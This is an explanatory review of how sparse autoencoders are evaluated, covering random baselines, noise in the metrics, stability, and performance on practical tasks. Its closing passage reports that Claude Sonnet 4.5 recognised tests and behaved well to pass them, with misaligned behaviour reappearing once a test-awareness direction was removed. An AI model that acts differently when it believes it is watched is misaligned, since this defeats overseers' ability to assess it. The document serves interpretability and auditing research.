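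Zhang and Wang object to two other features of the usual score. A yes-or-no test doesn't measure how strongly a latent responds, so they give a model the latent's description and ask it to rank three texts by how strongly each activates the latent. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial latents, comparing each correct description with a false one that swapped strong and medium activations. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

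The usual score also gives every latent equal weight, although a few account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

dominance = zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ

In a typical SAE with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active together made up 7.8% of the total. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The average gap was small, and Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed none, but for BatchTopK SAEs the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter 69.9%. An average over all latents can therefore hide that the latents contributing most to an SAE's reconstructions are less interpretable than the others.

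## Dictionaries with random parts that score almost as well

An SAE can score well on many of these measures even if part of it is never trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of SAEs at random values, trained the rest and compared the results with fully trained SAEs. Some of the partly random SAEs scored within a few points of the fully trained ones. The researchers also used artificial data to test whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right directions.

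### Recovering 3,200 known directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation vector as

a = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is a direction of length 1, bᵢ is 1 if that direction is active and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 directions were active at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so in principle they could match the data exactly. A true direction counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

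In the more realistic version of the test, the most common directions were active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK SAEs recovered only 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Common directions dominate because training minimises the squared error averaged over all inputs. If we ignore overlaps between directions, leaving out direction i adds

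pᵢ · E[cᵢ²]

to the average error, where pᵢ is the probability that the direction is active. The strengths had the same distribution for every direction, so missing one that is active on 5% of inputs costs 500 times as much as missing one that is active on 0.01%. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activations, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE could ignore that half entirely and its explained variance would hardly change.

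Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every direction was equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK). With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different combinations of about 20 directions add up to something close to a given vector.

TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the equally common directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to their stricter limit, which makes a TopK SAE use the same number of latents on every input. TopK also recovered directions best when they ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs best there. But on a real language model, TopK SAEs showed no special advantage over their partly random versions.

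### Three partly random SAEs

The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder learns to make the best use of them.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but they can move as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
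- The frozen encoder has random, fixed weights, which largely determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | 1-sparse probing | 5-sparse probing | RAVEL (editing facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
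| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability and editing scores, and the frozen decoder produced the probing score. The interpretability score of 0.87 comes from a single run, and the main text gives it as 0.88.

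The frozen decoder in the table also depended partly on the language model, because the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly at random instead, its probing score was 0.67.

"Match" is also too strong a word for some of these results. Across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of 1-sparse probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Real differences could easily have gone undetected in the other comparisons, since there were only three runs per SAE. The best baseline was also further behind when the probes could use five latents (0.05) than when they could use one (0.03).

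On RAVEL, an edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, for an average of 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05.

In the later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could match them without scoring well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B as the only informative one for this test.

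### How much a frozen SAE can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°. Suppose s is a latent's starting direction and t is a useful direction perpendicular to it. Training could produce

v = 0.8s + 0.6t

which has length 1, stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large step towards t.

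Korznikov and colleagues argue that the limit makes meaningful directions almost impossible to find. They calculate that the chance that at least one of the 73,728 starting directions lies within the limit of a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This effectively rules out a latent that points exactly along a given true direction, but a latent could still lean towards it, as v does towards t.

They also tested stricter limits. The last row below is for the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions. The soft-frozen decoders also started with uniformly random directions.

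| Lowest allowed cosine | Largest turn | Explained variance | 1-sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The researchers emphasise that probing and editing scores changed little between 0.80 and 0.95. But editing scores and explained variance both drop much more between 0.95 and completely fixed directions. Most of the soft-frozen decoder's success at editing therefore seems to depend on turning its directions at least slightly, so that success is weak evidence that random directions are good enough.

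Probing scores show no such pattern, probably because probing uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was trained in every row of the table. The automated interpretability score also uses only activations. Freezing the encoder is therefore a stricter test for both measures, and the SAE with a frozen encoder did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Its probing score of 0.64 keeps about three fifths of the trained SAE's lead over guessing.

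That is still a lot for latents that respond to random patterns. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large dictionaries inflate probing scores, because some of their tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a given label by chance, and the probe needs only one of these.

They introduced the soft-frozen decoder because directions seemed to move little during ordinary training. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.82 in the first 10% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they started. But the trained SAE's advantage depends on how strictly the baseline is frozen. In the comparison of BatchTopK SAEs, the trained SAE's explained variance was 0.07 higher than the soft-frozen decoder's and 0.28 higher than the frozen decoder's.

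Some tests do separate trained from random directions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". It tested whether changing a few latents could make the model answer as if the sentence had been different. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. This may be because the test limits the number of changes, and a random dictionary would have to spread the same change over many latents.

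Korznikov and colleagues recommend that researchers proposing a new SAE design also train all three baselines on the same data and compare the results on each measure. Scoring far above the baselines would be better evidence of learning than a high score alone.

### SAEs for untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on versions of Pythia with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they also used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with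 new random noise every time the token occurred.

A judging model scored each latent by reading its description and passages with some tokens marked, then deciding whether the marks showed where the latent was active. The scores for random and trained transformers were often similar, especially for the larger models, while the control scored close to guessing. Explained variance was often similar too. Loss recovered wasn't a useful comparison, because a random transformer predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

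The control points to a likely cause. In every version except the control, a token such as "papers" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and even a random network can turn it into a recognisable pattern. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where z contains the few non-zero coefficients. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The sparse coefficients are the same although the directions have changed, so an SAE may recover structure that was already in the text even if the network has learned nothing. Real transformers also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks sometimes made their inputs easier to represent sparsely. The researchers could not determine which effect matters more.

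The latents of random transformers were mostly simple. One responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". To measure this simplicity, the researchers took the passages that activated a latent most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and rises as it spreads over more. For trained transformers, entropy increased in later layers, while for random ones it tended to stay low. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that were spread over many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The average interpretability score hid this difference.

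Replies in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly accepted the results but blamed the way researchers evaluate SAEs. Latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, so they can get high scores in a random transformer. One reply pointed out that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues had tried a one-layer model with random weights and also found many single-token latents, but could make little sense of the others.

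Heap and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They originally titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but changed the title to identify the metrics as the problem. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained transformers than in random ones.

A test with known answers can make the difference between trained and random transformers obvious. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used SAE latents from transformers that read chess moves to work out the position on the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for a trained transformer and 0.01 for a random one. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is a special case because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words. A chess position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so latents that each respond to one token would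 reveal little about it.

### Random weights in medical imaging

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between reconstruction and a practical task. The researchers trained Matryoshka SAEs on representations of 909,873 CT and MRI images. The representations came from BiomedParse (a network for biomedical images), DINOv3 (a general image network) and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For each network, the researchers tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity.

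They then used the latents to classify the anatomy shown in the images. The last column gives the AUC of classifiers that used the networks' original representations without an SAE.

| Network | Explained variance of SAEs | AUC with SAE latents | AUC without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890 to 0.941 | about 0.82 at best | 0.907 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649 to 0.841 | about 0.85 at best | 0.912 |
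| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587 to 0.915 | 0.606 to 0.651 | not reported |

The best SAEs for the random network reconstructed its representations about as well as many of the SAEs for the trained networks did, but their latents were much less useful for classification. The fairest comparison is with the best SAEs for the trained networks, which scored about 0.82 and 0.85, rather than with the original representations, which scored about 0.91. Guessing gives 0.5, and the random network's SAEs beat it by less than half as much as the trained networks' best SAEs did.

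Reconstruction also poorly predicted which trained network would give the more useful latents. Every SAE for DINOv3 explained less variance than every SAE for BiomedParse, yet the best one for DINOv3 did better at classification.

Wesp and colleagues also measured how coherent the latents were, using labels for the organs in each image. For each latent, they took the ten images that activated it most, calculated how much the images' sets of organs overlapped, and multiplied this by a score that was higher when fewer organs dominated. The average for the ten best latents in each SAE ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse and 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network. The last two ranges overlap, so only some of the BiomedParse SAEs were clearly better than the random network on this score, although Wesp and colleagues describe the random network as well below both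 trained ones.

The SAEs for the random network may have had a low AUC because the network's representations lacked the necessary information, which even a perfect SAE couldn't recover. Without an AUC for the representations themselves, we can't tell how much the SAEs lost. The experiment shows that classification can detect whether a network has learned something useful. To test whether it can also detect a poor dictionary, we would need partly random SAEs on the trained networks, like those of Korznikov and colleagues.

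## How much of the disagreement is measurement error

Two scores can rank the same SAEs differently for three reasons. One score may vary randomly, so its ranking would change if someone repeated the test. One may be faulty, meaning it doesn't measure the property it is supposed to. Or both may be accurate but measure different properties. Repeating the test reduces random variation, but it doesn't fix a faulty score, and if the scores measure different properties, it only makes their disagreement clearer.

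Chanin checked six of SAEBench's measures for the first two problems: automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of k-sparse probing. The newer version of k-sparse probing, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original uses five. Chanin did not check absorption or unlearning.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin first scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times on each measure, changing only the random seed, so any variation came from the test itself.

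| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation (s) | s as a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 0.031 |
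| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 36% | 0.063 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column answers a practical question. If two SAEs get one score each, how far apart must the scores be before we can conclude that one SAE is better? If a single score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has standard deviation σ√2. We have only an estimate of σ from five runs, so the cutoff comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has 95% of its values between −2.78 and 2.78. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

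2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes with five latents, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008, so an SAE that scores 0.81 is reliably better than one that scores 0.80. For TPP with 50 latents, it is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083. An SAE would have to score at least 0.177 to be reliably better than one that scores 0.094, which is nearly twice as much. With 20 latents, the number that SAEBench uses for its main results, the smallest reliable difference (0.063) is larger than the score itself (0.045), so even an SAE that scored zero would not be reliably worse.

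Averaging several runs per SAE lets us reliably detect smaller differences. With n runs per SAE, the smallest reliable difference is t × s × √(2/n), where t depends on n. This is about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. The paper's rules of thumb, 1.6s and 1.0s, are lower than its formula gives, so people who use them would accept differences that could be due to chance.

RAVEL's overall score varies little between runs, but the two scores it averages vary too much to be dependable on their own. The cause score, which measures whether the targeted fact changes, had a standard deviation of 0.019, and the isolation score, which measures whether other facts stay the same, had one of 0.018. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the actual figure was 0.001. Runs that changed more of the targeted facts must therefore have disturbed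 more of the others.

### Scores during training

Rescoring doesn't show how much the result would change if someone trained the SAE again, or stopped training a little earlier. Chanin therefore trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100, and scored each at 28 points during training. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread between the four SAEs with the fluctuations of each one from checkpoint to checkpoint:

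signal-to-noise ratio = standard deviation between SAEs / standard deviation between checkpoints

Before calculating the ratio, Chanin removed the gradual trend from each SAE's scores. The ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for the original probing test with one latent, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Explained variance therefore separates SAEs most sharply. That may be one reason researchers rely on it, but a precise score can still measure the wrong thing.

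SCR and TPP sometimes fell during training. SCR with ten latents dropped by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the test deleted at most ten latents, but fell for all four when it deleted 50 or more. The paper's summary that TPP gets worse with training therefore holds only for the larger deletions.

Chanin treats such a decline as a sign that the metric is faulty, on the assumption that training should improve an SAE. But more training may also increase absorption, as the comparison of SAEs trained on different amounts of data suggested, which should lower a score for separating concepts. The decline is a reason to suspect the metric, but only a test with known concepts can show whether the score is wrong.

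A second set of SAEs was closer to the choices that researchers usually face. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, and trained each variant three times. This made it possible to divide the variance of each score into three parts:

| Measure | Between variants | Between training runs of a variant | Between checkpoints |
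|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Original probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5% | 15% | 80% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share of variation in scores that lay between variants exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%: sae-probes with one or five latents, RAVEL, and four basic measures such as squared error and explained variance. For the original probing test, the choice of variant affected the score far less than random variation between training runs did.

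For nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different in each of the three training runs. That is fewer than the 13 or so (37.5%) expected if the best variant were chosen at random. The variance shares are better evidence of how much of the disagreement is measurement error.

### Comparing scores with known directions

A perfectly repeatable score can still be wrong. Chanin checked for this using SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's collection of artificial activations with 16,384 known directions. The directions are random vectors in 768 dimensions, adjusted to reduce their overlap, and about 34 are active at a time. Of these directions, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. Each tree has one direction at the top and three levels below it, and each direction above the bottom level branches into four more specific ones. A direction can be active only if the one above it is, and only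 one of the four can be active at once, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.

The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has concepts. Chanin assumed that the SAEs would learn roughly the 4,096 most common directions, and wrote artificial versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests for directions inside and outside this group. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so this experiment could not cover them.

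The audit included 35 trained SAEs, from five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. The column headings give the number of latents each test used, first for probing, then for SCR and TPP.

| Test | 1 or 10 | 4 or 100 | 16 or 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one covered direction | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
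| Probing, combinations of covered directions | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probing, combinations of covered and uncovered directions | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, covered directions | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, uncovered directions | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, covered directions | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing accuracy tracked the true directions fairly well but did not reliably separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents and a single covered direction, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

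TPP was more closely related to directions the SAEs should not have learned than to those they should have. Better SAEs scored lower on SCR when the test deleted 500 latents. Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, which contained 4,096 true directions and their exact activations. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents.

A likely reason is that the test deletes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary may hold the unwanted property in a single latent, so deleting ten also removes nine others, and some of those may carry information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the property over ten latents would lose less of this information. This would also explain why SCR gets worse as the number of deleted latents grows.

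Different settings fail the two tests. TPP with ten latents rises during training but does not correlate with the true directions, while TPP with 500 latents has a correlation of 0.60 but falls during training. SCR with ten latents has a correlation of 0.65 but falls during training for the BatchTopK SAEs. No setting of SCR or TPP in the table passes both tests, which supports Chanin's advice to avoid these metrics, but only SCR with 100 or 500 latents clearly fails both.

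Even when the true directions are known, quality can be measured in more than one way. Chanin also calculated an F1 score for whether latents were active at the right times. Probing's correlations with F1 were lower, between −0.22 and 0.52 for the same tasks. Raising L0 makes latents active too often, which lowers F1 but hardly affects how well their directions match the true ones. Chanin uses a lenient standard, accepting a metric if it tracks either measure of quality.

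The more reliable metrics also have a blind spot. Chanin took a real SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but had another latent's direction. These are the scores before and after, from a reduced version of the tests:

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
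| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Sae-probes and automated interpretability depend only on the encoder, so they did not detect the damage. SCR and TPP do detect it, so they can separate broken SAEs from working ones, even though they rank working ones poorly. Among the measures in the table that Chanin recommends for general use, only RAVEL depends on the latents' directions.

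### What remains of the Matryoshka SAEs' lead

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs came first on absorption, probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Excluding SCR and TPP leaves three first places, and the one on probing is doubtful because it comes from the original probing test. Scores on that test depend heavily on the training run, and two single scores must differ by 0.035 to be told apart.

Rescoring noise alone would not explain their lead on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30 to 40% on the measures with the clearest differences, which include SCR. At a score of 0.263, a 30% margin is about 0.08, well above the smallest reliable difference of 0.031. But because of what SCR measures, the lead is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It is still some evidence, because SCR had a positive correlation with the true directions in Chanin's test when it used 20 latents, as in SAEBench.

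The lead on RAVEL is more reliable because RAVEL scores vary little when recomputed and depend on the latents' directions. The lead on absorption has not been checked in a comparable way.

SynthSAEBench provides independent support, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE five times and found little variation between runs. Matryoshka SAEs generally still recovered the true directions best when the researchers changed how strongly the directions were correlated, how often they were active and how deep the family trees went. But ReLU SAEs did best when the strength of each direction varied a lot. The researchers did not try data without family trees, so they did not test whether Matryoshka SAEs have any advantage when there is nothing to absorb.

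### Scores for single latents

Chanin found little variation in the automated interpretability score, but every run used the same procedure and averaged over 1,000 latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed the procedure and followed the scores of individual latents. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, about 250 latents at a time, and varied the collection of texts, the random sample of passages that activate a latent, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description.

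Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's design did, on both models and all four versions of the score tested. On the original version, which correlates predicted and actual activations, the sample of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia-160M, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for the yes-or-no version on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

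To measure how consistent the scores were, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

An ICC of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time, while 0 means two scores for one latent are no more alike than scores for two different latents. For the yes-or-no version, the ICC was 0.82 to 0.93 when only the wording of the description changed, but 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B when the sample of passages changed.

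The ten highest-scoring latents in one sample were therefore mostly different from those in the next. Two random selections of ten latents out of 250 would share 0.4 on average, and the overlap between samples was often close to that. Yet the average score barely changed. On Pythia-160M, the yes-or-no version averaged between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts.

These results are compatible with Chanin's, because an average can rank SAEs consistently even if the scores of single latents are too noisy to compare. If a latent's score had a standard deviation of 0.1 from run to run, the average over 1,000 latents would have a standard deviation of 0.1/√1,000, or about 0.003. Chanin measured 0.004, and 0.002 when every run used the same latents.

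Such choices affected which latents Wang, Hu and colleagues selected as the most interpretable tenth in their steering study. If their scores were similarly noisy, the selection was partly random. That randomness could explain why the selection failed to improve steering on the Gemma models, but not why it made steering worse, since a random selection would on average do as well as no selection.

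The comparison between procedure and design is somewhat lopsided because it compares the combined variance from four sources with the variance from one. Some of the variance also reflects real differences between datasets, since a latent for programming terms should behave differently on computer code and on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two broad collections of text. Van der Ben and colleagues draw their conclusion mainly for comparisons between papers, which often use different procedures. Within a single study such as SAEBench, every SAE goes through the same procedure, so most of these choices cannot favor one design by accident. Van der Ben and colleagues also test only whether the scores are consistent, not whether consistent scores would measure interpretability.

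### Stability and the starting point

Researchers also use consistency as evidence about the concepts themselves. If two SAEs trained on the same activations find the same directions, those directions seem more likely to reflect the network than accidents of training. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this stability in *Archetypal SAE* by pairing the directions of two SAEs so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. For TopK SAEs trained on the image network DINOv2, that average was only 0.54.

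Their remedy was to keep each direction close to real activations. They first reduced the activations to 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C, and then built the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. Λ allows a small deviation from that average. The resulting SAEs had a stability of 0.93. Making them stable seemed to barely worsen reconstruction, since they explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for ordinary TopK SAEs.

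Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the gain to the starting point. The archetypal SAE starts with W as an identity matrix, so its first dictionary consists of the cluster centres. Every run uses the same centres and so begins training with the same dictionary. Ordinary SAEs usually start from different random directions in each run.

They tested this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its starting directions. The table shows the distance between two trained dictionaries (1 minus the stability score, so lower is more stable) and the explained variance.

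| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, cluster centres as start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. In another experiment, on Pythia-160M, each run started from a different random dictionary for both kinds of SAE. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones. The archetypal constraint made the two runs converge more slowly.

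Their other objection is that when all activations share a large average, directions built from them have a high cosine similarity whatever they represent. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9, but after we subtract the shared part, (3, 0, 0), they are perpendicular and their similarity is 0. Subtracting the average activation reduced the mean similarity among cluster centres to almost 0, from 0.36 for Pythia-160M and 0.30 for DINOv2. The archetypal SAE paper says that its activations were standardized, which would remove this problem. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library, though the published experiments may still have included it.

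Starting every run from the same point is a legitimate way to get repeatable results, but that repeatability isn't evidence that the concepts are right. Stability supports a concept only if runs with different starting points produce it. An SAE whose decoder kept the same random directions in every run would have a perfect stability of 1 without having learned any directions.

The ablation is small. It used images of rabbits, one layer of one language model and one group of settings, whereas Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet. It also doesn't address their other results. For example, they checked whether each kind of object in artificial collages of four objects had its own latent, and archetypal SAEs for DINOv2 scored 0.94, against 0.81 for TopK SAEs. This advantage might also come from the starting point, but nobody has tested that.

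### How much noise can explain

Chanin also measured how closely the metrics agreed with one another. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four SAEs of clearly different designs and sparsity, and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants.

We can estimate how much of this noise could cause. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of two scores' variance that are not noise, then roughly

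observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

A signal-to-noise ratio of 3 means that the signal has nine times the variance of the noise, so r is about 0.9. Two such scores that measured the same property would have a correlation of about 0.9. With a ratio of 1.5, both r and the correlation would be about 0.7. Among the four very different SAEs, most metrics had ratios of 1.5 or higher, so noise alone does not explain an agreement as low as 0.44. With only four SAEs, though, 0.44 is a rough estimate.

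For the similar variants, noise can explain much more of the disagreement. Lasting differences between the SAEs, whether from the variant or the training run, made up 35% of the variance in sae-probes scores with one latent and 27% in automated interpretability scores. If both scores measured the same property, their correlation at a single checkpoint would be about √(0.35 × 0.27), or 0.31. The average correlation was 0.08, which is not clearly different from 0.31 with four SAEs. Noise alone may therefore explain why the scores disagree about two versions of the same design, but it usually can't explain disagreement about very different designs.

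The remaining disagreement comes from faulty scores or from real differences between the properties they measure, and telling these apart requires cases where the right answer is known. SCR with 500 latents is faulty, because its correlation with the true directions has the wrong sign. But reconstruction and recovery of the true directions can conflict even when both are scored accurately. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same 16,384 directions into fewer dimensions, making them overlap more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the true directions less well.

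SAEs also do worse than linear probes at detecting concepts when noise is low and the correct answers are known. On the same artificial data, ordinary linear probes detected the 4,096 most common directions with an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. The comparison favors the probes somewhat, because each probe had a threshold tuned for F1, while an SAE latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. But the gap cannot come from concepts that aren't directions, because every concept in these data is a direction, as SAEs assume.

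## Which criterion should decide the choice of method

Careful measurement can show that two scores really conflict, but it cannot show which score should decide the choice of method. Researchers choose different criteria because they use extracted concepts for different purposes, and because they disagree about whether a network has one correct set of concepts.

### Performance on practical tasks

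Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants practical tasks to decide. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare SAEs with, and they are unsure whether such concepts exist. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, SAEs should already make something new possible. The team therefore compared its SAEs with simple methods at detecting harmful intent, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. It would have been encouraged even if the SAEs had only come close, as long as they worked in a clearly different way. In March 2025, after a linear probe had beaten the SAEs, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

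The team based its change of plans on more than one experiment, since other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, unlearning and steering. The few successes with clear baselines mostly came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it would be easier to find tasks where they do better than other methods. They still expected SAEs to help with debugging puzzling behaviour, and they saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign.

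Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) extends the argument to interpretability research in general. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had measured progress by performance on tasks instead of by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. New SAE designs had lowered this error, but the researchers did not know how low it needed to be or what lowering it would allow them to do. They now recommend choosing a long-term goal, finding a present-day task that tracks it (a "proxy task"), and trying the simplest methods first.

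Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not provide a better one, despite years of work on them.

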